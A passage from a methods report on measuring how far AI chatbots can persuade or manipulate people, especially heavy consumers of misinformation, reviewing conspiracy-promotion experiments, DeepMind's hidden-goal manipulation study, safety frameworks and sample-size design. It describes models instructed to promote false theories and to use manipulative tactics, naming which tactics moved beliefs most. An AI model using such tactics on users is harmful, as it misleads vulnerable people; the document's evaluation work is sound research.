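This is a reassuring sign that the new beliefs weren't firmly held, but outside a study few people get a correction of each false claim within minutes of hearing it. Heavy consumers may be especially unlikely to get one. In the browsing data that Lavigne and colleagues collected around the 2020 election, 3.8% of people who denied that Joe Biden was the rightful winner had opened a fact-check about election fraud, compared with 7.9% of those who accepted his win. Trump supporters who read an article questioning the fraud claims went on to see one that didn't question them within a week 34%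 of the time, twice the rate for Biden supporters. So even if a model moved heavy consumers no further than other people at first, the effect could last longer, because what they see next is more likely to reinforce it.

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. In about 15% of the promotional conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. Even when it did as instructed, promotion had only about two thirds of its effect in the second study. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or presented misleadingly, much like the vaccine headlines on Facebook.

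The fourth study compared four newer models that were not instructed to be accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they promoted a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite being told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Promotion changed what they were willing to post far less than debunking did, so a person may come to believe a theory without wanting to spread it.

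The researchers had a good reason to recruit only people who were unsure. Believers and sceptics differ in more than their beliefs, so if a model had debunked theories to believers and promoted them to sceptics, the effect of the argument would have been confused with differences between the two groups. But because everyone started near the middle, the experiment measured persuasion among people whose beliefs had the most room to move. The results can't show how far a model would entrench a committed believer, whether it would make that person more likely to act, or whether it could make someone who firmly rejects a theory start to doubt that it's false.

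The researchers screened participants only on their belief in the theory they named. Someone who firmly believes twenty conspiracy theories could still take part by naming another that they were unsure about. The sample may therefore include heavy consumers, tested on theories about which they might be open to persuasion. But the researchers didn't record what participants read in ordinary life, so nobody can pick out the heavy consumers' results.

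### Trust, reliance, isolation and illness

To find out who is most susceptible, the team pooled all four studies and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics for those that predict larger effects. They used it to estimate each person's "swing", the expected difference between their change in belief after promotion and after debunking. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

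Political views, religiosity, race and age had no reliable link with the swing, which fits Coppock's argument. Attitudes to AI predicted it best. Each standard deviation of extra trust in AI went with about 5 more points of swing. Frequent AI users swung about 4 points less, and people with more education were slightly harder to persuade.

The swing combines the effects of promotion and debunking, so it is an imperfect measure of who is at risk. Two people could both have a swing of 30 points, but promotion might raise one person's belief by 25 points and the other's by only 5, with debunking accounting for the rest. A misleading model is much more dangerous to the first person. Women, for instance, moved further than men mainly when the chatbot argued against a theory. An evaluator interested in harm should look for predictors of the effect of promotion alone.

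Whether people who rely on chatbots are easier to mislead depends on whether reliance means believing what a chatbot says or using it often. In these studies, people who trusted chatbots more tended to be more susceptible, while frequent users tended to be less so. Frequent users may have learned to spot mistakes, or people who are hard to persuade may use AI more. We can learn little from either result about someone who talks to one chatbot for hours a day and consults little else, since an ordinary survey sample would include very few such people.

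Trust in AI can't fully explain persuasion, either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that debunking conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

Distrust of other sources could make people either harder or easier for a model to persuade. In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, people with less trust in institutions changed their minds less when the model debunked their conspiracy theory. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) found that people who accepted the scientific consensus on climate change rated ChatGPT's answers on the subject as more credible. Someone who distrusts scientists may well discount a chatbot that repeats what scientists say, but might find it more credible if it agreed that scientists were lying, and would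 be less inclined to believe anyone who contradicted it. If so, distrust would make people harder to persuade with accurate claims and easier to persuade with misleading ones, and debunking experiments would identify the wrong people as most susceptible. This is a guess, but an evaluator could test it by measuring trust in institutions before a model promotes a false claim.

The case for larger effects among isolated or ill people rests mostly on plausible mechanisms and individual reports, such as those of delusions that developed during very long conversations. An isolated person may have nobody to say that an idea sounds strange. Psychosis can make it hard to judge whether an idea is realistic, and a serious physical illness gives someone a reason to hope that a false cure works. In their 2026 analysis, Costello and colleagues report no results for isolation or illness, so their finding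 that most personal characteristics matter little doesn't count against these possibilities.

Even if isolated people are much easier to persuade, susceptibility and exposure would have a positive covariance for websites only if isolated people also see more false content there, and they might not. A link between isolation and exposure is more plausible for chatbots, because someone with few people to talk to may spend more time talking to a machine. An evaluator should therefore measure susceptibility and exposure for the same route, rather than combine a chatbot experiment with browsing data and assume that the same people score high on both.

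### Similar averages can hide a small group

A small group could be highly susceptible even if effects look similar across parties, ages and levels of education. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* explains, a subgroup effect is an average over people who share some attribute. Those people may respond very differently from one another.

Suppose an experiment includes 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, and ten people in each party are highly susceptible. The model moves those twenty people by 50 points and everyone else by 9. The average effect is 9.41 points in both parties, which looks like perfect parallel persuasion.

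Researchers can measure the right attribute and still fail to detect its effect. Suppose all twenty are among the 500 most isolated participants. They make up 4% of that group, so its average effect is 10.64 points, compared with 9 for everyone else. With realistic variation between people, the margin of error on that 1.64-point difference would be about 2.5 points either way, so the researchers would probably report that isolation made no significant difference.

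Similar averages do rule out a large susceptible group concentrated in one of the categories. If the model moved a fifth of Republicans by 50 points and everyone else by 9, the Republican average would be about 17 points, and an experiment of this size would easily detect the gap between 17 and 9. So the existing evidence makes it unlikely that, say, a fifth of one party is extremely easy to persuade, but 1% of the population could still be.

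*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* provides direct evidence that individuals respond very differently. In its experiment, belief fell by an average of 7.1 points among people whom a chatbot tried to dissuade and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. The standard deviation of the changes was 16.7 points in the chatbot group and 5.8 points in the control group. If the chatbot had moved everybody by the same amount, the changes would have been about equally spread out in the two groups. Instead, some people moved much further than others, and 12% went from belief to scepticism, compared with fewer than 1% in the control group.

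The people who moved furthest may not be generally susceptible. Some may have got an unusually good argument, or held a theory that was easy to rebut. In the 2026 studies by Costello and colleagues, the average swing ranged from 18 points for theories about Area 51 to 39 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. One person could therefore move further than another because of the theory they held, even if both were equally easy to persuade.

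Testing the same people more than once would help separate these explanations. An evaluator could give each participant several conversations about unrelated false claims, some with a persuasive model and some with a neutral one, and correct the false claims at the end. If the same people's beliefs change most on each claim, but only with the persuasive model, those people probably have a lasting susceptibility. If different people's beliefs change most each time, the cause is more likely to be the claim or the conversation. The evaluator could then compare lasting susceptibility with participants' browsing records and chatbot histories to see whether the people who are easiest to persuade also see the most misinformation.

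## Check what existing evaluations can say about heavy consumers

The largest published experiment on AI persuasion may have included hundreds of heavy consumers, but its published results don't distinguish them from other participants. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants. If the most exposed 1% of people joined as readily as anyone else, about 770 of them took part. With half of them in a control group, that would be enough to measure the effect on heavy consumers to within roughly three points.

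A reader can judge how much an evaluation reveals about heavy consumers by asking six questions:

- Where did the participants come from? A survey panel leaves out everyone who never joins one.
- Whom did the researchers exclude? Tests of attention or writing improve the data, but they may remove people who are ill, exhausted or suspicious of researchers.
- What was the dose, a single conversation or several over weeks or months?
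- Did participants choose the conversation, or did the researchers assign it?
- What did the researchers measure? A change of opinion about a tax is weak evidence about whether someone would stop taking a medicine.
- Which groups have separate results? The most useful comparison is between people who see a lot of false content and people who see little. Age and party are poor substitutes.

### The checklist applied to six evaluations

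Besides the 2025 experiments, there are four other evaluations of political persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies on two American policies. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested models against champion debaters and professional canvassers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies that compared models with human persuaders.

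The table adds Google DeepMind's manipulation study. Prolific, which appears in four of the rows, is a website where people take part in research for pay.

| Study | Participants | Dose | Outcome | Separate results for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 UK adults on Prolific | 9 minutes on average | Agreement with political statements | People who initially disagreed |
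| Lin and colleagues | Voters in the US, Canada and Poland | About 6 minutes | Candidate preference | Each candidate's opponents |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 19,145 people on Prolific | Median of 7 turns | Support for two policies | Initial supporters and opponents |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 6,923 people on Prolific | Median of 10 to 14 minutes | Agreement with policies, donations | 14 characteristics |
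| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 crowd workers in the UK, US and India | At least 5 turns | Beliefs, petitions, use of a bonus | Countries and topics |
| Hölbling and colleagues | 17,422 people on Prolific and two similar sites | One message or one conversation | Mostly attitudes | None |

None of the six reports an effect for people with high exposure to false content. All of them rely on forced exposure, but they differ in what participants knew. In the election experiments, according to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard. In the 2026 contest with debaters, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine, by contrast, knows it is a machine but doesn't expect it to have an agenda.

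The samples also seem to differ from the people who see the most misinformation. Participants in the first of the two benchmark experiments averaged 39 years old, whereas exposure to false stories is highest among people over 65. Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues removed people who failed a test of writing or engagement before the conversation began. This screening makes sense for collecting clean data, but nobody knows how many heavy consumers fail such tests.

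The choice of topics can exclude people too. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues picked policies with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in both directions. An evaluator who follows this rule will never test a claim that 5% of people believe strongly and everyone else rejects, but heavy consumers may see many such claims.

Few of these studies measured behaviour. In one that did, the 2026 donation experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also measured behaviour, by asking 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Citing that work,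 Hackenburg and colleagues note that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A small effect on heavy consumers' beliefs would therefore not rule out a large effect on their behaviour.

### What the subgroup results show

The most consistent subgroup result is that models can move people who start out on the other side. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* adds that people with strong partisan identities moved as well. The model also strengthened the views of people who already agreed with it, but according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* it appeared to have more effect on opponents.

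In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. We can learn little from these figures about a heavy consumer who already believes a false claim and asks a chatbot for more. The second benchmark experiment provides no evidence about that case, because Chen and colleagues always had the model argue against the participant's existing view.

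The 2026 contest looks like the best source of subgroup evidence, but its subgroup results measure the gap between models and human persuaders. The researchers split participants into 49 subgroups using 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and the models beat the humans by a statistically significant margin in 45 of them. A group can be very easy to persuade without that gap being unusual. Suppose a model moves isolated people by 40 points and canvassers move them by 33, while the figures for everyone else are 14 and 7. The model's advantage is 7 points in both groups, although it moves isolated people almost three times as far.

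Only two of the 14 characteristics were reliably associated with the size of the advantage. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the policy at the start and 3.7 among those who were fairly supportive. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently.

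The same study has an odd feature that matters for anyone thinking about weights. In its three experiments on attitudes, 4,055 people supplied 16,088 conversations, or about four each, because participants could return to discuss another policy. Someone who came back often had more influence on the average than someone who came once. The result therefore leans towards people who do a lot of surveys, when an evaluator of misinformation would want it to lean towards people who see a lot of misinformation. (The models' advantage did hold in people's first sessions.)

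The benchmark suggests that the make-up of a sample matters. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare the models with a campaign advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, also on Prolific, in which the advertisement had moved 9.7% of viewers to its side. When they reweighted the earlier participants to match the new ones on ten characteristics, including age, party and views on other policies, the estimate fell to 5.9%. If two samples from the same website can differ this much, heavy consumers could differ from both by more. The same technique could reweight a sample by exposure to false content, if someone had measured that exposure.

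The meta-analysis pooled 12 comparisons and found almost no difference between models and human persuaders, with an effect of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). It compared models with human persuasion rather than with a neutral chat, so the result doesn't show that the models had no effect. The meta-analysis is also out of date, because Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025 and both of the 2026 studies found that newer models did better than humans.

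Pooling studies can't make up for the people missing from all of them. Every participant in the meta-analysis came from an online panel, and nearly half came from a single paper. Results varied a great deal between studies, and chance accounts for only about a quarter of that variation. But the studies differed in model, topic and format, so the variation is not evidence about differences between individuals.

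### Inside Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on three topics. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was told not to deceive. The rest talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told to use manipulative tactics.

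Afterwards, participants could act on their choice by giving part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking money on their investment strategy, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody could come to real harm.

The team counted how many people switched sides among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

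| Subject | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had its largest effects on financial choices and its smallest on health. In the health test, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Participants in that test found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards were also unusually persuasive because the researchers presented them as reviews by ordinary users.

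Instructions to manipulate more than tripled the proportion of replies with manipulative tactics on public policy, as the report noted earlier, but they often made no difference to the outcome. The team compared the two versions of the model on two measures of belief and two of behaviour in each subject, and found a significant difference in only three of the 12 comparisons. (A language model did the counting of tactics. It agreed with human raters on just 57% of a set of difficult examples, so the direction of the increase is more trustworthy than its exact size.)

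A developer who measures only how often a model uses such tactics could therefore misjudge its influence, because the type of tactic may matter more than the number. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less belief change, while casting doubt on other sources of information and blaming an outside group were correlated with more. These correlations are weak, and the model may have changed tactics in response to the person. Still, an evaluator should test the last two tactics on heavy consumers, because people who already distrust the news might respond to them more strongly than typical crowd workers do.

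The large group differences the study reports are between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of this could be due to the materials, since each country had its own policies and India had its own funds. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an average from one population applies to another.

Participants also answered questions about their trust in AI and, depending on the topic, their financial literacy or concern about health. The published comparisons don't break the effects down by these answers. Doing so would be tricky anyway, because participants answered after the conversation, which might have influenced what they said. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of how vulnerable populations could be exploited to future work.

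### Why an odds ratio hides who changed

The study reports its main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the proportion of people who changed after talking to the model, and p₀ is the proportion who changed after reading the cards. On public policy, 45.7% switched sides with the hidden-goal model and 31.5% with the cards. The odds are 0.84 and 0.46, so the odds ratio is 1.83.

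An existing preference for a fund became much stronger in 49% of people who talked with the model told to manipulate, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. The first share is just under three times the second. The odds ratio for this result is 4.76, the highest in the study, which could easily be misread as almost five times as many people.

The larger problem is that the study records each person only as changed or unchanged. A move from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as switching sides, but a move from 5 to 45 does not. For people who already lean the model's way, a belief counts as stronger if it moves at least halfway to the end of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 95 qualifies and a rise from 60 to 79 does not. An odds ratio of 1.83 could come from many small shifts among people near the middle or from a few large changes of mind, which pose quite different risks.

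A reader also can't tell how many people the model affected. In every 100 people, 14 more switched sides with the hidden-goal model than with the cards. The model may have won over 14 people whom the cards would not have persuaded, or it may have won over 30 such people and failed to persuade 16 others whom the cards would have convinced. Any comparison of two group totals has this limitation, including an average effect in points.

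The odds ratio for a whole sample can also fall outside the range of the odds ratios for its parts. Imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 10% would switch sides after reading the cards and 31% after talking to the model. In the other, the figures are 90% and 97%. The odds ratio is about 4 in each group, but in the combined sample 50% switch with the cards and 64% with the model, so the odds ratio is only 1.8. An evaluator therefore can't calculate an exposure-weighted effect from the overall odds ratio. Average effects for each group can be weighted by exposure, and so can the percentages of people who switched, so evaluators should always publish those percentages.

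In the real data, a few heavy consumers would barely affect the result. On public policy, 508 people who started out opposed talked to the hidden-goal model, so the most exposed 1% would be about five people. The odds ratio would be the published 1.83 if two of the five switched sides, in line with everyone else, and 1.88 if all five did. Both values fall within the 95% confidence interval of 1.43 to 2.35, so the study could not distinguish a model that converts every heavy consumer from one that persuades them at the same rate as anyone else.

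### Simulated participants

Some evaluators replace people with language models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests whether one model can change the opinions of another that plays a voter, and it also includes tests on humans. The 2026 version evaluates ten newly released models and includes the same kind of test. In principle, an evaluator could simulate thousands of heavy consumers this way without exposing anybody to harm.

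The DeepMind team's experience is a reason for caution about simulated participants. The team wrote four characters for them, combining high or low knowledge of the subject with high or low resistance to persuasion. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to these characters contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 22.3% without those instructions. Both rates were more than double those with real people. The researchers think that simulated participants behave differently from real people in conversation.

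An evaluator who simulates a heavy consumer would also have to guess how easily the character should be persuaded, and the result would mostly reflect that guess. Simulations are more useful for testing what a model says to someone who describes an illness or a conspiracy theory.

### What safety frameworks and laws ask for

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection, and since September 2025 the list has included harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Because the threshold concerns total harm, a model could in principle reach it by slightly misleading millions of people or by doing great damage to a few thousand.

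However, Google's evidence is about averages. The study by Akbulut and colleagues explains the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, Google's published document on the model's abilities and risks. Those methods measure whether a typical crowd worker is more likely to change after a conversation than after reading cards. To assess harm on a large scale, Google would also need to estimate how many people will have such conversations, who they are and what they will do afterwards.

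OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion but dropped it. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities. The highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. "Almost anyone" includes the people who are hardest to persuade, so the threshold was not based on an average or a total, and a model that could talk 1% of users into anything would have fallen far short of it.

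In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under the framework. It said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These measures could protect heavy consumers, for example if a model refuses to promote a false cure to anyone. But the framework now has no threshold for persuasion, so no result on a persuasion test would require OpenAI to act under it.

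The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess, and describes it as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This description covers total effects and one small group, which matters because of its power rather than its vulnerability. A company could follow it closely and still concentrate on voters and ministers, though the code also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics.

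Only the AI Act itself focuses on vulnerable people. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans subliminal and purposefully deceptive techniques that have such effects. Harm to a single person can be enough, so low average harm across users would not be a defence.

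The Act's list does not include heavy consumers of misinformation. A 75-year-old who spends all day on conspiracy sites might be protected because of age, and a person with a psychotic illness because of disability, but a healthy 40-year-old with the same habits probably would not be. An evaluator who wants evidence relevant to the ban would have to recruit by age, disability and poverty instead of browsing history.

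Akbulut and colleagues also point out that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so no trial will directly show that a model meets the legal definition. They measure small changes instead, such as a decision about a £1 bonus. Evaluators then have to judge whether someone who risks a pound on bad advice would also risk their savings.

### The case for general samples

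Most evaluators use general samples, and one good reason is precision. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024. Suppose people's final ratings, after allowing for their first ones, typically vary by 20 points. With 1,000 participants per version, the margin of error on the difference would be under 2 points. With 50 heavy consumers per version, it would be about 8 points, and an evaluation would probably miss the improvement.

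General samples also make it easier to compare models, because another team can recruit roughly the same kind of people from Prolific a year later. Heavy consumers are much harder to recruit consistently. If one team finds them through browsing logs and another through conspiracy forums, an apparent difference between two models might come from differences between the people recruited. Chen and colleagues repeated their benchmark after about three months with mostly newer models, and the order of the companies barely changed. In the second round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 moved 15.6%, Gemini 3 moved 14.7% and Grok 4 moved 11.8%.

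But the same benchmark contains signs that a ranking may not hold for every audience. Claude was clearly ahead among people who initially opposed the policies, at 26.2% against 20.9% for GPT-5, but the two were level at about 12% among people who initially supported them. The models' instructions mattered even more. When told to rely on facts and evidence, Claude moved 20.3% of people and GPT-5 only 11.0%, but with a plain instruction to persuade, GPT-5 appeared to be slightly ahead. If the ranking can depend on people's starting views and on one paragraph of instructions, it could also be different for heavy consumers.

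The strongest argument is ethical. A typical volunteer who hears a false claim about a supplement and then learns the truth is unlikely to be harmed. The DeepMind team ended each session with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood the deception. Someone who already believes that scientists lie may not accept the explanation, and could leave with one more false belief or with proof that researchers do deceive people. Even a short persuasive conversation could be dangerous for someone with a delusional illness.

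Yet such people can still talk to the model after release, even if experiments exclude them, for as long as they like and with no consent form or correction at the end. This is a reason to look for safer ways of studying them, such as testing whether a model can correct a false belief instead of creating one. A developer who has tested only a general sample also should not describe the model as safe for everybody, because such a test can support claims only about people who resemble its participants.

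## Recruit enough heavy consumers

Heavy consumers are rare by definition, so an evaluator who wants to compare them with other people has to recruit them specifically. The number needed depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the question is whether a model moves heavy consumers 3 points further than other people on a 100-point scale. The experiment then has four cells, because half of the heavy consumers talk to the persuasive model and half have a neutral chat, and the other participants split the same way. The result is the effect on heavy consumers minus the effect on others, so it contains the sampling error of four separate averages. The number of people needed in each cell is:

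n = 4 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 3, n is about 2,180, so the experiment needs about 8,700 conversations.

Half of those conversations are with heavy consumers, which makes 4,360 people. If the group is the top 1%, the evaluator has to measure the exposure of about 436,000 people to find them. A general sample would need about 220,000 conversations. Only about 2,200 of its participants would be heavy consumers, but there would be so many others that the estimated effect on those others would have almost no sampling error. Equal cells therefore reduce the number of conversations but not the number of people to screen. Adding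 more ordinary participants is a useful compromise, because they are easy to find.

| Design | Heavy consumers | Conversations | People to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample, top 1% | 2,200 | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| Equal cells, top 1% | 4,360 | 8,700 | 436,000 |
| 10,000 others, top 1% | 2,790 | 12,800 | 279,000 |
| Equal cells, top 5% | 4,360 | 8,700 | 87,000 |

Prolific, the usual source of participants, is too small for any of the top 1% designs. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prolific has 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the UK and 12,785 in Canada. Even if all of them took part, and heavy consumers had joined Prolific as readily as anyone else, only about 1,700 would be heavy consumers. A study with 300 heavy consumers and 3,000 others is more realistic, but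 it would have 80% power only for differences of about 8.5 points or more.

The cheapest way to reduce these numbers is to make the outcome less noisy. If adjusting for people's first ratings lowers the standard deviation from 25 points to 18, every figure in the table falls by almost half.

### What the top 5% gains and blurs

Defining heavy consumers as the top 5% of users instead of the top 1% means screening a fifth as many people to recruit the same number, and it covers more of the exposure. In Eady and colleagues' Twitter panel, the top 1% accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and the top 10% accounted for 98%.

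But most members of a wider group have far less exposure than those at the very top. In that panel, people in the top 1% averaged about 22 times as many exposures as people in the next 9%. If a model moves people in the top 1% by 3 points more than everyone else, the average for the top 5% is only 0.6 points higher than for the other 95%. Detecting this smaller difference would take 25 times as many participants as detecting the 3-point one, and would mean screening more than two million people. Widening the group reduces the screening only if the next 4% also respond more strongly, by at least 0.9 points in this example. An evaluator who widens the group should record each person's exact exposure, so that the top 1% can still be analyzed separately.

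### Dividing the sample and weighting the results

An evaluator who wants the exposure-weighted effect, rather than the difference between groups, should divide the sample by a different rule. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, give the standard formula for optimal allocation:

people from a group ∝ weight × standard deviation / √(cost per person)

The formula also works with exposure weights. If heavy consumers carry 80% of the weight, and the two groups have equal variances and recruitment costs, heavy consumers should make up 80% of the sample. If each heavy consumer instead costs 16 times as much to recruit, the best share falls to 50%.

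The right allocation also depends on the top share, which nobody has measured for chatbots. The next table shows the 95% margin of error on the exposure-weighted effect for 1,000 participants, again with a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Heavy consumers in the sample | If the top share is 80% | If the top share is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (general sample) | ±25 points | ±3.3 points |
| 50% | ±3.6 points | ±4.2 points |
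| 80% | ±3.1 points | ±6.6 points |

If exposure is as concentrated as on Twitter, a general sample is nearly useless for this purpose, because ten people account for 80% of the weight. A sample that is half heavy consumers does reasonably well in both cases, so it is the safest choice until someone measures the top share.

The evaluator then has to reweight the results, because a simple average of such a sample doesn't describe any real population. In the earlier example, heavy consumers move 3 points and everyone else moves 1, so a sample split evenly between the two groups would average 2 points. Weighting the groups by their shares of the population (1% and 99%) gives the average effect of 1.02 points, and weighting them by their shares of exposure (80% and 20%) gives the exposure-weighted effect of 2.6 points.

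Reweighting corrects for inviting extra heavy consumers, but not for which of them declined. If only the more trusting ones take part, giving them more weight uses their responses to represent people who declined and may respond quite differently.

### Where to look

There are five main ways to find heavy consumers, and each misses different people.

| Route | Main cost | Who is likely to be missing | Sign of failure |
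|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing panel | The company's fees and months of tracking | People who dislike being watched | Likely heavy consumers refuse the tracker more often |
| Donated data | Software for each platform, and people who give up halfway | Intensive users and people who distrust researchers | Donors and non-donors give different survey answers |
| Voter-file match | Access to voter records and platform data | People with no public account in their own name | People who accept differ from the rest of the file in age or party |
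| Adverts in fringe communities | Adverts and staff time | Quiet members, and everyone outside those communities | Each advert attracts a very different group |
| Survey screening | Hundreds of thousands of short questionnaires | People who forget or hide what they read | Browsing logs show little false content for many recruits |

**Browsing panels** are the best starting point where they exist, because the company that runs the panel already knows what its members have visited. But most panels are small. *Rally and WebScience* (Kohlbrenner, Kaiser et al., 2022) reviewed 290 studies that recorded how people used their devices. The studies that bought data from a research provider had a median of 2,651 participants, or about 27 people in the top 1%. Even the Nielsen panel of 140,000 had only about 1,400. Researchers also have no direct contact with members of a commercial panel, so the company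 would have to agree to invite members to an experiment.

According to *Exposed* (2025), people on YouGov's browsing panel earn points for joining and for each full month of activity, and they can pause or remove the tracking software at any time. Someone who pauses it before opening a conspiracy site will look like a light consumer.

In **data donation**, people download their own history from a platform and give it to researchers. It is the only one of the five routes that can directly measure what someone has received from a chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used the right of access in European data protection law to collect full conversation histories from 300 users.

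Many people who agree to donate their data never finish. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those succeeded, or roughly a quarter of all participants. People who trusted researchers were more likely to agree and to finish.

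The heaviest chatbot users may be especially reluctant to share their data. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected donated chat logs from 237 users of the companion service Character.AI. More intensive users were less likely to donate, though people who confided more in the chatbot were more likely to. But Sehgal and colleagues found no such gap in usage among weekly ChatGPT users who had already donated their chat histories. Those who later refused to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. An evaluator should therefore ask everyone about their chatbot use before requesting the data, then compare the answers of donors and non-donors.

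**Matching Twitter profiles to voter files** can reach far more people. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues linked about 1.5 million of 290 million profiles to American voter records, and could reconstruct what was available in the feeds of 641,144 active users. The top 1% would be about 6,400 people, which is more than the experiment needs.

But observing public accounts is much easier than recruiting their owners for an experiment. If one in twenty accepted an invitation, only 320 would take part, and the invitation itself might look like surveillance. Voter records do give the age and registered party of people who refuse, so the evaluator can see how they differ from those who accept. Platforms have since restricted access to the data that such studies relied on, or started charging for it, so an evaluator may not be able to repeat the matching.

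**Adverts in fringe communities** reach people who would never join a survey panel, but nobody knows what population the volunteers represent. *How Do Tor Users Interact With Onion Services?* (2018) had a similar problem. It recruited through the blog and Twitter account of the Tor Project, which makes a privacy browser. The respondents were mostly young and educated, and the researchers could not tell whether Tor users in general were too.

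Even if heavy consumers are common in a community, most heavy consumers may be elsewhere. Kalton and Anderson give an example where 5% of the population has a rare trait and researchers know of a small group where half the people have it. If that group contains only half of everyone with the trait, sampling it more heavily reduces the variance of the estimate by just 28%. Advertising in one forum also creates a risk that a member will explain the experiment to everyone else, which might show up as a burst of nearly identical answers.

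**Survey screening** is unreliable, though it looks like the easiest method. People are poor at reporting what they read, and many heavy consumers of misinformation would not call it that. Because heavy consumers are rare, even a few false claims can fill much of the sample with the wrong people. If 1% of people are heavy consumers and just 1% of the others claim to be, perhaps to qualify for a paid study, about half of the recruits will not be heavy consumers. Adding an invented website to the questionnaire's list of sites would catch some of them.

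Marketplaces bigger than Prolific supply many inattentive, duplicate and automated respondents, so Costello and colleagues used several layers of checks when they recruited through one, Cint, for their 2026 studies. Respondents' secret use of chatbots seems to be a smaller problem, at least on Prolific, where Sehgal and colleagues found it in 1% of submissions from weekly ChatGPT users. Among those users, 5% accounted for 64% of the cases.

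### Screening in two steps

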